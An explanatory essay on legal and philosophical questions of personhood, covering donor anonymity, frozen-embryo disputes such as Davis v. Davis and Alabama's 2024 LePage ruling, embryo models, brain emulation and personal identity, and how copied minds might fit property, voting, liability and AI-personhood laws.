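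The tests also make it hard to keep a sperm or egg donor anonymous. Even if a clinic keeps its records closed, the donor's cousin can take a test, and a match with the cousin may be enough to identify the donor. DNA testing also led the Florida couple to their daughter's genetic parents after their clinic's mix-up.

Some legislatures no longer promise donors anonymity, which clinics can no longer guarantee. Since January 2025, Colorado has required new donors to agree that people conceived from their donations can learn their identity at 18. Since 31 March 2025, French clinics have been able to use eggs and sperm only from donors who accept the same condition. Neither law makes the donor a legal parent. In Germany, a husband who agreed to the use of donor sperm cannot later contest his paternity, because he intended to become the father of a child he knew would not be genetically his.

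## Is a frozen embryo a child, property or something else?

Judges in frozen embryo cases have had to decide whether there is a child at all, a question that disputes over motherhood and fatherhood don't raise. Before IVF, every human embryo was inside a woman's body, so the law dealt with it through rules on abortion and on injuries to pregnant women. Nobody then had to specify whether "unborn child" meant a human being at an early stage of life or a child in the womb.

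IVF separated the two meanings, but at first only for a few days, because doctors had to transfer an embryo quickly or lose it. Freezing, which led to its first birth in Australia in 1984, removed that limit. A clinic can now fertilise a dozen eggs, transfer one or two embryos and store the rest. Experts at a Tennessee trial in 1989 thought frozen embryos would last about two years, but both sides in a later Alabama case accepted that they could last for decades. In that time the couple may divorce, die or stop paying for storage. American clinics hold more than a million frozen embryos, according to Sweet (2026), in *You're getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?*

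### Arguments about moral status

An embryo is alive and human, but its moral status is a separate question. Supporters of full moral status often argue that a fertilised egg becomes a newborn without any sudden jump, so any line drawn after fertilisation looks arbitrary. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replied in 1971 that an acorn also becomes an oak gradually, yet an acorn is not an oak. Fertilisation itself takes about a day, so it isn't a perfectly sharp line either. A stronger version of the argument is that the embryo is already the same organism as the later adult and so has the same status. People who tie moral status to having a mind reject the assumption that an organism's status never changes.

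Others appeal to the embryo's potential to become a person. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president has no presidential powers, so Jimmy Carter had no right to command the navy when he was six. Don Marquis gave a better argument in 1989, that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and an embryo may have such a future. But a frozen embryo will never develop unless someone thaws it and a woman agrees to carry it. Even then, according to figures cited in the Tennessee case, a transferred embryo had a 13% to 21% chance of implanting, and 56% to 75% of those pregnancies ended in a live birth, so its overall chance of being born was about 7% to 16%. Those low odds don't refute Marquis, since a patient with a 10% chance of recovery still has full moral status. The embryo's need for a woman's body matters more, because even if the embryo has a valuable future,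 perhaps nobody has a duty to provide it.

The possibility of twins is a reason to doubt that an individual exists from fertilisation. For about two weeks an embryo can split into identical twins, and at the eight-cell stage each cell, if separated, may be able to develop into a complete adult. People who believe that an individual does exist from fertilisation reply that a flatworm is one worm before it is cut into two living ones. That is a fair answer for embryos that never split, which is nearly all of them. But when an embryo does split, neither twin has a better claim to be the original, so it is hard to say that either began at fertilisation.

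Finally, an early embryo has no nerve cells and cannot feel or want anything. If only sentient beings have interests, nobody can wrong it by discarding it. A patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing either, but still has a brain that holds memories and plans and will regain consciousness. The sentience view resembles the brain criteria of death, except that an embryo may grow a brain while a dead brain will not recover. That difference brings back the argument from potential.

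### The 14-day limit

In 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for IVF and embryo research. In its 1984 report, the committee addressed how people should treat embryos rather than when a person begins to exist. It concluded that the law should give embryos some protection but not the status of a child. A majority of its members would allow research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, not counting any time the embryo was frozen.

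The committee chose 14 days mainly because the *primitive streak*, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about day 15. The nervous system has not begun to develop at that point, and the embryo will rarely split into twins afterwards. The limit therefore addresses the arguments from twinning and sentience, but not the view that full moral status begins at fertilisation. Three members opposed all embryo research. Warnock also wanted a number because anyone can count days, whereas scientists could argue endlessly over a rule about when an individual begins.

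Parliament adopted the limit in 1990 and many other countries followed, although the United States never made it federal law. At first it barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams came within a day or two of the limit and stopped. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on going further in 2021, and Britain's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit in 2024. The biology behind the original choice has not changed, but supporters of a longer limit argue that it could let researchers learn why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks.

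### Davis v. Davis

The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Davis v. Davis* (1992) was one of the first rulings on what a clinic should do with frozen embryos when a couple disagree about them. Mary Sue Davis had lost five pregnancies in which the embryo implanted in a fallopian tube. She and her husband, Junior, then spent $35,000 on six attempts at IVF. In December 1988 doctors collected nine eggs, transferred some of the embryos without success and froze the other seven. Junior filed for divorce two months later. The clinic was moving premises and had not given the couple its consent forms, so they had no agreement about the embryos.

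The trial judge relied on the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, who called the embryos "tiny persons". The judge held that they were children, that it was in their best interests to be born, and that Mary Sue should have custody. The Court of Appeals reversed, holding that Junior had a constitutional right not to have a child when no pregnancy had begun, and gave the couple joint control of the embryos. It did not say what kind of interest the couple had in them, but it relied on a case that treated an embryo as property.

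Tennessee's Supreme Court placed the embryos in an "interim category" between persons and property, and said they deserved "special respect because of their potential for human life". They could not be persons, because state law did not give even a foetus that could survive outside the womb the same status as someone already born. They were not ordinary property either, because they might develop into people.

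By then both had remarried. Mary Sue wanted to donate the embryos to a childless couple, and Junior wanted the clinic to discard them. The court held that the right to have children and the right to avoid having them were equally important, and weighed what each of them stood to lose. Junior had grown up in a boys' home after his parents divorced, and he strongly opposed fathering a child who might not live with both parents. Donation would have made him a genetic father with no say in the child's life. If the embryos were discarded, Mary Sue would have to live with knowing her treatment had been futile. The court considered this a real but smaller burden and ruled for Junior.

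The court's new category had little effect on this result. The judges called the state's interest in the embryos' potential life "at best slight", weighed only the adults' interests, and left the clinic free to discard the embryos. The category mainly stopped judges from holding a custody hearing, as if the embryos were children, or dividing them like furniture. The court said an equal division would probably have been the worst result for both adults, because some embryos would be destroyed against Mary Sue's wishes and others might be born against Junior's.

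Louisiana had already given embryos a much stronger status. Its 1986 statute made an embryo outside the body a *juridical person*, or legal person. Nobody could intentionally destroy it, and courts had to settle disputes in its best interest. Couples who did not want an embryo had to make it available for "adoptive implantation". This personhood was partial, since the embryo could inherit only if it was later born alive. But the legislature had defined the status, so clinics and couples knew the rules before they created an embryo.

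### When couples separate

Courts elsewhere usually start from one of three approaches. Under the *contract* approach, they enforce what the couple agreed before treatment. New York's highest court did this in 1998, when it upheld a form donating the embryos to research. Enforcing these agreements gives clinics and couples certainty, but the Tennessee court acknowledged that people starting IVF can hardly foresee how they will feel later. It still wanted courts to enforce them, and would weigh the parties' interests only if there was no agreement. Under this *balancing* approach, the person who wants to avoid parenthood normally wins, unless the other partner has no reasonable alternative for becoming a parent.

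Iowa's Supreme Court adopted *mutual consent* in 2003, which means neither partner can use, donate or destroy the embryos until both agree. In practice this favours whoever does not want a child, since the embryos stay frozen while the other partner gets older.

A New York dispute shows how much depends on the approach. Erin Millender and Adam Rubin created two embryos before their marriage broke down. According to ABC News' *Couple who split after undergoing IVF go to court over 2nd embryo* (2026), Rubin withdrew his consent to their use in June 2023. A Brooklyn court heard the case in December 2025 and awarded Millender both embryos. Doctors had told her the embryos were her only realistic chance of having a genetic child. She gave birth to a girl in September 2026, and in October an appeal court sent the question of the second embryo back to the lower court. Millender wants to use the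 embryo, and Rubin wants to donate it to science.

| Approach | What would happen to the second embryo? |
|---|---|
| Contract | Whatever the couple agreed in writing before treatment |
| Balancing, as in Tennessee | Rubin's claim is stronger than it was for the first embryo, because Millender now has a child |
| Mutual consent | It stays frozen until they agree |
| The embryo's best interests, as in Louisiana | Probably Millender gets it, because she would try to bring it to birth |

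Balancing can therefore lead to different outcomes for two embryos from the same couple, although the embryos have the same moral status. That is reasonable if the dispute is about who becomes a parent, but not if the embryos are children. Sweet reports that Americans have filed more than 500 cases over frozen embryos since 1980. The highest courts of nine states have ruled on disputes between intended parents without agreeing on a common standard.

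### The Alabama ruling

In December 2020 a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, wandered through an unsecured door into the fertility clinic in the same building. The patient took several embryos out of the freezer, suffered a burn from the cold and dropped them on the floor. Three couples lost embryos and sued the clinic and the hospital under the Wrongful Death of a Minor Act, an 1872 statute that lets parents claim punitive damages when someone wrongfully or negligently causes the death of their "minor child".

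The trial judge dismissed the couples' main claim because the embryos were not children. The couples had also claimed negligence in case the courts took that view, but the judge dismissed that claim too, partly because Alabama does not allow compensation for the loss of a human life. The judge therefore treated the embryos as human lives even after ruling that they were not children.

On 16 February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court revived the wrongful-death claims. The Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024) gives the vote as seven to two and says the decision was the first in the United States to count frozen embryos as children under a wrongful-death statute. Three days after the ruling, Florida Voters Against Extremism and Liberty Counsel's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024) put the full opinions before Florida's Supreme Court, which was considering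 a ballot measure on abortion.

The judges did not have to weigh the arguments about moral status, because the clinic and hospital accepted that an embryo is a human being whose life begins at fertilisation. Justice Jay Mitchell, who wrote the main opinion, therefore treated the case as a matter of reading the statute:

- The Act does not define "child", but the court had held in 2011 and 2012 that it covers an unborn child at any stage of pregnancy. Dictionaries also support this use of the word.
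- Nothing in the Act makes an exception for unborn children outside the womb.
- If the word were ambiguous, a constitutional amendment that Alabamians adopted in 2018 would require courts to favour the unborn.
- The state's homicide law covers only an unborn child "in utero", but this sets a minimum for civil law and does not limit it.
- Whether the ruling would make IVF too expensive was a question for the legislature.

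Mitchell also repeated the couples' argument that the clinic's reading would leave a baby unprotected if scientists ever grew one to term in an artificial womb.

Chief Justice Tom Parker agreed and added a theological argument. Citing Genesis, Thomas Aquinas and John Calvin, he wrote that the people of Alabama had recognised that every human being bears God's image, even before birth. He did not expect IVF to end, because other countries allow it while limiting how many embryos doctors create or transfer.

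Justice Brady Mendheim agreed with the result but not with the claim that the law was clear. IVF was impossible in 1872 and for a century afterwards, and people had always used "unborn child" for a child in the womb. He thought the Act could cover frozen embryos because the court had for decades been extending it to earlier stages of life. He urged the legislature to take over the issue.

Justice Greg Cook, in dissent, asked how readers in 1872 would have understood the Act. Under the common law at that time, no one could be liable for killing an unborn child. Mitchell had cited an 1864 dictionary that defines "with child" as pregnant, but Cook pointed out that its main entry applies "child" to infants "from their birth". The court had extended the Act in 2011 largely because the legislature had rewritten the homicide law in 2006, and that law covered only children in utero. Cook would have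 let the negligence claims proceed, which would have given the couples a remedy without calling the embryos children. Justice Will Sellers also dissented on the wrongful-death claims, and called the comparison between an embryo in a freezer and a foetus in its mother "intellectual sophistry".

Mendheim described the problem best, since past usage could not show whether an "unborn child" had to be in a womb. Mitchell asked whether the Act contained an "exception" for embryos in a freezer, which assumed the point in dispute, that the general rule covered them. Cook appealed to the original meaning in 1872, but that meaning, as he described it, would exclude foetuses that Alabama law now protects. His better evidence is the 2006 law, in which legislators chose the words "in utero".

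The couples' contracts were also hard to reconcile with the ruling. One couple had told the clinic to destroy any embryo after five years in storage, and another had agreed to donate theirs to research that would destroy them. No parent could lawfully agree to either for a born child. The court left the trial judge to consider whether these agreements barred the claims.

### A law that left the definition alone

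Piatt and Goldsmith explain in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C* (2024) that clinics usually create several embryos because some will fail to implant or be miscarried. After the ruling, any of these losses might lead to a lawsuit over the death of a child. The University of Alabama at Birmingham stopped IVF treatment within five days, and two other providers soon followed. Some patients had already begun hormone injections.

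On 6 March, less than three weeks after the ruling, Alabama's governor signed a law that protected people providing or receiving IVF services from lawsuits and prosecution if an embryo was damaged or died. The law gave manufacturers of equipment and supplies more limited protection. Several clinics resumed treatment within days.

In the new law, the legislature changed who could be liable but did not amend the 1872 Act or decide whether an embryo was a child. A frozen embryo in Alabama is therefore still a child under the Act, even though a clinic is immune if it destroys one. Someone who broke into a clinic and smashed the freezer could still face a wrongful-death claim, because the immunity covers only people involved in IVF. The immunity also leaves future patients with little recourse against a careless clinic. If the legislature had called embryos property, the couples could at least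 have sued for their loss.

Legislators had good reason to act quickly, and a vote on what embryos are would probably have delayed the patients' treatment. But the immunity law gave judges no guidance on whether Alabama's other laws protecting children cover embryos. In May 2024, a majority of the Supreme Court of Alabama refused to rehear *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (2024). Sellers dissented again, writing that the ruling had come as "a surprise, if not a shock" to patients who had never had a chance to be heard.

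### Utah, Washington and the clinics

The Alabama couples sued over an accident, but plaintiffs in Utah are challenging the routine IVF practice of discarding unused embryos. In May 2026 an anti-abortion ministry called Voice for the Voiceless sued seven Utah fertility clinics, claiming that the practice violates the state's wrongful-death law. The Highland County Press' *Lawsuits challenging embryo disposal could hinder IVF* reports that an anonymous patient joined the suit. She says her clinic didn't tell her that it would discard her unused embryos or that she could put them up for adoption.

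Her complaint about consent would be serious even if embryos were property. The wider claim would also affect patients who knowingly chose to discard their embryos. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Frank Mylar, argues that a fertilised egg is "a human being that's entitled to rights", and that the same reasoning would apply in other states with similar laws. The ministry includes Alabama, Louisiana and Missouri among those states, although Alabama's immunity law would be an obstacle.

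The federal government used similar language the following month. The Office of Population Affairs' *Embryo Adoption Awareness and Services* (2026) invited organisations to apply for nearly $2 million in grants to promote embryo adoption. The programme dates from 2002, but according to The Conversation (2026), the new notice describes IVF embryos as "children who already exist and are in need of ...". The office's guidance for applicants in *Embryo Adoption Awareness and Services (EAA)* (2026) requires projects to "center the rights and long-term well-being of the child", with background checks and home visits for people who want to adopt. Grant recipients may not use the money to create, discard or destroy embryos.

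The Heritage Foundation's *A Pro-Life Win for Embryo Adoption* praised the notice for treating embryos as "genetically complete and distinct human beings". The National Women's Law Center's *Why the Trump Administration is Calling Embryos "Children" & Why It's Dangerous* sees the notice as part of a strategy to ban abortion nationwide. The notice has little legal force of its own, but Epstein Becker Green's *Federal Embryo Adoption Program Raises Potential Legal Questions for Reproductive Health* counts nearly 40 uses of "child" or "children" for frozen embryos and warns that plaintiffs may cite the wording in lawsuits against clinics. The wording adds nothing to the argument over whether embryos are children.

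Uncertainty about laws meant to protect embryos has already affected some patients, and it helped lead one couple to have theirs destroyed. Allison Mertzman and her wife, who lived in California, were storing nine embryos in Michigan when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. They had two daughters and wanted more children, but Mertzman had been diagnosed with breast cancer the year before. *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws' Unknowns* (Weinstock, 2026) reports that the couple feared they might be liable if the embryos were damaged on a journey through states that give embryos legal rights. They asked the clinic to destroy all nine. Mertzman's illness and the $3,000 annual storage bill also made waiting difficult, but she called the end of the constitutional right "the tipping point".

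Weinstock also describes doctors who fear criminal charges, or wrongful-death suits that their malpractice insurance would not cover. Sweet quotes Julia Hesse, a lawyer for fertility clinics, who says that a clinic faces unlimited liability for embryos it stores for $500 or $1,000 a year. Hesse wants a ten-year limit on storage, which would also let clinics deal with embryos whose owners have disappeared. Under Mylar's theory, enforcing such a limit could cause a wrongful death.

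### What counts as an embryo?

Courts and legislatures have disagreed about what an embryo is legally, but they could all assume it began with an egg and a sperm. Researchers can now make *embryo models* from stem cells, without fertilisation. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's laboratory in Israel reported a model that resembled a human embryo at about 14 days, with early forms of the tissues that support a pregnancy. Sweet reports that Hanna hopes to grow such models to harvest useful human tissue. McKay (2026) writes in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no American law determines when a model stops being just a replica of an embryo.

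Rules that start from fertilisation do not fit these models. Mitchell defined a child as a member of the human species "from fertilization until the age of majority". If a model could develop into a baby, that baby would not meet the definition, although nobody would doubt that it was a child. The 14-day limit also fits poorly, because a model can reach a later stage without passing through all the earlier ones, so its age in days is a poor guide to its development. The sentience argument adapts more easily because it applies to anything with a working nervous system, however it began.

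Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the law should define an embryo by what it can become. A group of human cells would count if it could form a foetus when given the support it would have in a pregnancy. This definition would cover both natural embryos and sufficiently good embryo models, but it would be difficult to apply. The direct test of a human model would be to transfer it into a woman's uterus and see whether a foetus formed, which the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines forbid. When researchers in China transferred monkey embryo models into monkeys, a few of the animals showed early signs of pregnancy that soon stopped.

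## What would count as the same person if a mind could be copied?

Legislatures have yet to decide what embryo models are, even though the models already exist. Nobody has copied a human mind, but philosophers have argued about the possibility for decades, and several American states have already passed laws that might apply to a copy.

A *brain emulation*, or upload, would be a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's behaviour and perhaps their mind. At present each of us has one body, and our memories, character and legal obligations stay with it. If a clinic ran an emulation while the original person was still alive, two beings would remember the same childhood. "The same person" could then mean the same living body or the same continuing mind.

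Whether an emulation would have moral status is a separate question from whether it would be the person who was scanned. It might feel pain as keenly as anyone and still be a different person from the original, as an identical twin is.

### What an emulation would need

The work has three stages, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025):

1. Researchers record how the neurons (nerve cells) in a living brain fire.
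2. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace every neuron through the images. The result is a wiring diagram, or *connectome*.
3. They build a model in which neurons affect each other as the diagram shows, adjust it until it matches the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

With present methods, the second stage destroys the brain. The emulation would start after the volunteer was dead by every criterion that any country uses.

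Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which works in the same way as the original, from a simulation, which only gives the same outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An emulation would either remember or report that it didn't.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress |
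|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete wiring diagram; models reproduce some behaviours |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in a female brain; 166,700 in a male brain and nerve cord | Complete wiring diagrams; models reproduce some circuits and movements |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brains scanned; wiring diagrams not finished in 2025 |
| Mouse | 70 million | No complete wiring diagram |
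| Human | about 86 billion | No complete wiring diagram |

The female fly's diagram, from the FlyWire project, appeared in October 2024. The male's followed in September 2026 and is the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. But these diagrams leave out much of what a working model needs. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), they show how many connections link two neurons, but not how strong or fast they are. The diagrams also omit each cell's electrical properties.

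Modellers fill these gaps with guesses, which sometimes work surprisingly well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a model of the fly's brain the same properties. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons still activated neurons that real flies use for feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a fly-brain model making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this fly cannot form memories. A human emulation with the same defect would remember nothing that happened after the scan.

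Public demonstrations have made the field look more advanced than it is. After the male fly's diagram came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demos did not run the full loop from senses to movement. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes more careful work, which researchers presented at a conference in November 2026. They had connected each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When they prompted the fly to turn left or right, its neurons behaved much like those of a living fly.

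Mapping larger brains is still far too expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. AI has replaced much of the human labour and may reduce the price further. But it can't supply missing recordings of brain activity, and nobody has yet recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that a human emulation will take a few more decades.

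### Would an emulation have moral status?

*Functionalists* think something is a mental state because of the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes us cry out and pull away. On this view, an emulation has the same mental life if its states play all the same roles.

The philosopher David Chalmers supports a similar conclusion about consciousness with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that behave identically. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on reporting that the sky looks bright blue. If her consciousness faded gradually, she would be badly wrong about her own experience while still reasoning well. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that she would stay conscious.

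On biological views, consciousness depends on what brains are made of or how living bodies work. John Searle compared a computer model of the brain to a model of a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. This assumes that consciousness is like a storm, when it might be more like arithmetic, which computers really do perform. But functionalists have to accept strange results too. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China, linked by radio, with each person doing the job of one neuron. It is hard to believe that the country would feel a pain that none of its people felt.

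Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that sufficiently accurate emulations would be conscious. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Searle could accept that principle and still deny that it applies to any emulation.

In 2014 Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, suggested that while the doubt lasts, researchers should assume an emulated animal may have any mental property the real animal has. If they would give a mouse a painkiller, they should give the emulated mouse an equivalent, perhaps by switching off its pain signals. This precaution is sensible because it puts very little burden on a laboratory. It is harder to apply to a human emulation's claim to a house or a vote, because someone else may lose what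 the emulation gains.

### Would it be the original person?

John Locke argued in 1694 that being the same person is different from being the same human organism. He held that if a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, entered a cobbler's body, the person in that body would be the prince and would be accountable for what the prince had done. Locke called "person" a "forensic term" because we use it to decide who deserves reward or punishment.

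Thomas Reid published an objection to Locke's memory test in 1785. In his example, an old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being flogged at school, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Locke's followers replied that *psychological continuity* is enough, meaning a chain of overlapping memories along with lasting character and intentions.

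In the 1950s, Bernard Williams raised a problem for the view that having someone's memories and character makes you that person. Suppose a man named Charles wakes up with the memories and character of Guy Fawkes. If that makes him Fawkes, then his brother Robert would also be Fawkes if the same thing happened to him. But the brothers are two different people, so they can't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that a person cannot survive without bodily continuity. In 1970 he added that if you learned that someone would replace your memories with another man's and then torture you tomorrow, you would still be afraid.

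Animalists such as Eric Olson go further and hold that each of us is a living organism, so no emulation could be the person in the scanner. The hardest case for them is a transplant of the upper brain. If surgeons moved yours into another body, the patient who woke up would have your memories and plans, while your old body might still be breathing unaided. Many people think that patient would be you. Psychologists have tested such reactions to copying and transplants. Physical continuity can also branch, since surgeons might one day put each half of a brain into a different body.

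Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a *teletransporter*, which records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. In his branch-line case, an improved machine leaves the traveller alive. The traveller can talk to his replica, but he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. Parfit argued that the traveller should regard having a replica who lives on as about as good as ordinary survival. In Parfit's view, psychological continuity is what matters, and the replica has it. There is, he argued, no further fact about whether the replica is "really" the traveller.

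This is very hard to believe from the traveller's position. His replica will finish his book and raise his children, but he expects to experience nothing after this week. Parfit's defenders can answer that a traveller who dies in the scanner is no better off, and nobody can say how a few extra days of life make things worse. That is a good argument for treating the two cases alike, but a frightened traveller could equally use it as a reason to refuse both machines.

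David Lewis tried in 1976 to show that identity matters after all. He thought of people as extended through time, like roads. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and on Lewis's view two people shared the traveller's body before the scan. Each of them survives, one on Earth and one on Mars. Awkwardly, this means the number of people sitting in a room today can depend on whether a clinic copies one of them next year. Parfit objected that if one branch soon ends, only one of the two people gets the survival they both wished for before the scan.

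In 2010 Chalmers set out two arguments about uploading that seem to conflict. If a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming him, the copy is apparently not Dave, who is still there. Destroying Dave can't turn somebody else into him, so he would not survive a destructive scan either. But suppose doctors replace 1% of his brain with equivalent circuits every month. He seems to survive each operation, and after 100 months he is entirely artificial. The doctors could work faster, until the whole process took seconds and closely resembled a destructive scan.

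Chalmers was unsure whether people would survive destructive uploading but fairly confident that they would survive gradual uploading. The argument for gradual uploading has a weak point, because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but removing grains one after another eventually does.

### Nora and her copy

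Suppose a future scanner does no damage. Nora owns a house worth $300,000, owes $400,000, is married to Tom and has a vote. On Monday a clinic scans her and starts an emulation. On Tuesday the original dies.

| View | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A person is a living organism | The original is Nora and the copy is someone new | Nora is dead |
| A person continues as whoever is psychologically continuous with her, if there is only one candidate | Neither is Nora | Nora ended on Monday |
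| Parfit: continuity matters, not identity | Both have what matters in survival | The copy still has it, so little is lost |
| Lewis: two people shared a past | Both were Nora all along | One of them is dead |

If a person is an organism, the original keeps everything on Monday. When she dies on Tuesday, Tom becomes a widower, Nora's vote ends, and her creditors take the house but lose the remaining $100,000 they are owed. The copy has Nora's skills and could earn her salary but owes nothing, so a debtor who thought of the copy as herself might be tempted to use copying to escape her debts.

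The single-candidate rule gives absurd results here. Nora would have stopped existing when the clinic switched on a computer, and Tom would be a widower even though the original was still at home with him. A court would need a tie-breaker, as a California court did when two women each met a test of motherhood. Most judges would probably favour the original, who has Nora's body as well as her mind.

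If Parfit is right that no deeper fact distinguishes the two claimants, judges have to decide who owns the house on other grounds, such as what is fair to Tom and the creditors.

Lewis's view works well for property and debt, because the law already has rules for sharing them. Under a joint tenancy, the surviving owner takes the whole house when the other dies. Under joint and several liability, a creditor can pursue either debtor for the full $400,000 but can collect it only once. On Tuesday the copy would therefore own the house and owe the debt. The view works much less well for the marriage and the vote, because Tom would have unknowingly married two women, and two people would have cast Nora's single ballot at every past election.

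The marriage also involves Tom's consent. The copy remembers the wedding and may love him as much as the original does, but he agreed to have one wife. The fairest solution would be for the original to remain his wife on Monday, and for Tom and the copy to choose whether to marry after the original dies.

Nora could sign an agreement before the scan to prevent disputes, but it would bind the copy only if the copy is Nora, which is the question the agreement was meant to avoid. The copy would remember signing it either way, but if she is someone new, she would be remembering a promise that another woman made.

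### Votes, money and blame

Some writers have proposed rules that would apply without settling who the original person is. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that if people could duplicate themselves freely, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election. They suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share their vote with them. If Nora made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so she would gain no voting power by making more.

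This rule needs an exception for theft. If a hacker stole Nora's scan and ran 999 copies, her share would fall to a thousandth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. That would protect Nora but disadvantage copies who had done nothing wrong. Sharing a vote also becomes harder to justify once the copies have lived separate lives for twenty years and disagree about politics.

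If every copy could claim a basic income, rapid copying would soon exhaust the budget. Digital minds might also cost much less to support than humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. They suggest that anyone creating new minds might first have to deposit enough money to support them or apply for a permit under a quota.

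*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* confuses one being who has an unusually strong claim with many beings who have ordinary claims. The difference matters for policy because limiting the number of copies helps only if the claims are large due to the number of copies.

Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, but they hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. Under their proposals, copies could count separately when the state considers their welfare and together when it counts their votes. British law similarly lets a dead man count as a father on a birth certificate but not for inheritance.

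In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict what people would do with copied minds rather than what they should do. He expects competition between copies to push wages down towards the cost of running a copy. Many copies would exist for only a few hours, do one task and then end, which he thinks they would see as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying. Copies of the same original would form "clans" that could share finances, reputation and legal liability. Hanson may well be right that such attitudes to ending would spread, since employers would prefer workers who had them, but their spread would not be evidence that those workers were right about death.

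Bostrom and Shulman also think that related copies may share rights and responsibilities. We already hold a man of 70 responsible for what he did at 20, and two copies made a minute ago are much more alike than he is to his younger self. This argument is convincing for anything the original did before the copying, such as Nora's debt or an undiscovered fraud, but much less convincing for later acts. If the copy robs a bank on Monday afternoon, the original neither chose the robbery nor could have stopped it, and punishing her would be like punishing a robber's twin. The exception is an act that Nora planned before the scan and left for the copy to carry out.

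Joint liability might still be necessary if copies did not fear punishment. A group whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves could send one copy to commit a crime and let the state delete it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest penalties that frustrate the group's goals or fall on whoever created the group. Fining a group for a member's crime would be easier to justify than imprisoning its innocent members, since courts already fine companies for what their employees do.

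### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have decided what cannot be a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property.

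Legislators passed these laws in response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals and to worries about AI, not to uploads. A judge would have to decide whether Nora's copy counted as "artificial intelligence" when its intelligence came from a human brain. Even if it did not, the computer running it might be an "inanimate object". If the laws did apply, the copy could not inherit the house on Tuesday, even under Nora's will, and Nora's creditors could not sue it. The bans may also be easier to avoid than they look. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up a company with no human members and let software run it, which would give the software many of a legal person's powers.

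Pope Leo XIV defended a similar position in his 30 October speech *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain and do not mature through relationships. He warned that giving AI systems legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims to face "a faceless entity" (English text in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*).

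His warning about responsibility is serious, because a company that could make an AI system legally responsible for harm might give the system no money and leave the victims without compensation. But the law can prevent this by keeping the company liable as well, as it often does when an employee causes harm. The Pope's description of machines also fits emulations less well than chatbots. An accurate copy of Nora would remember growing up in a family, and functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether it would feel joy or pain. If it did, denying it personhood would leave it with no rights against the company running it, which could pause, sell or delete it.

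### Does it help to decide early?

Lawmakers who decide before anyone has copied a mind avoid some of the pressures in the earlier cases. No surgeon is waiting for an organ, no child has grown up with one of the claimants, and no patient is halfway through treatment, as some in Alabama were in 2024. But the companies that might own the copies can already lobby, before any copy exists to speak for itself.

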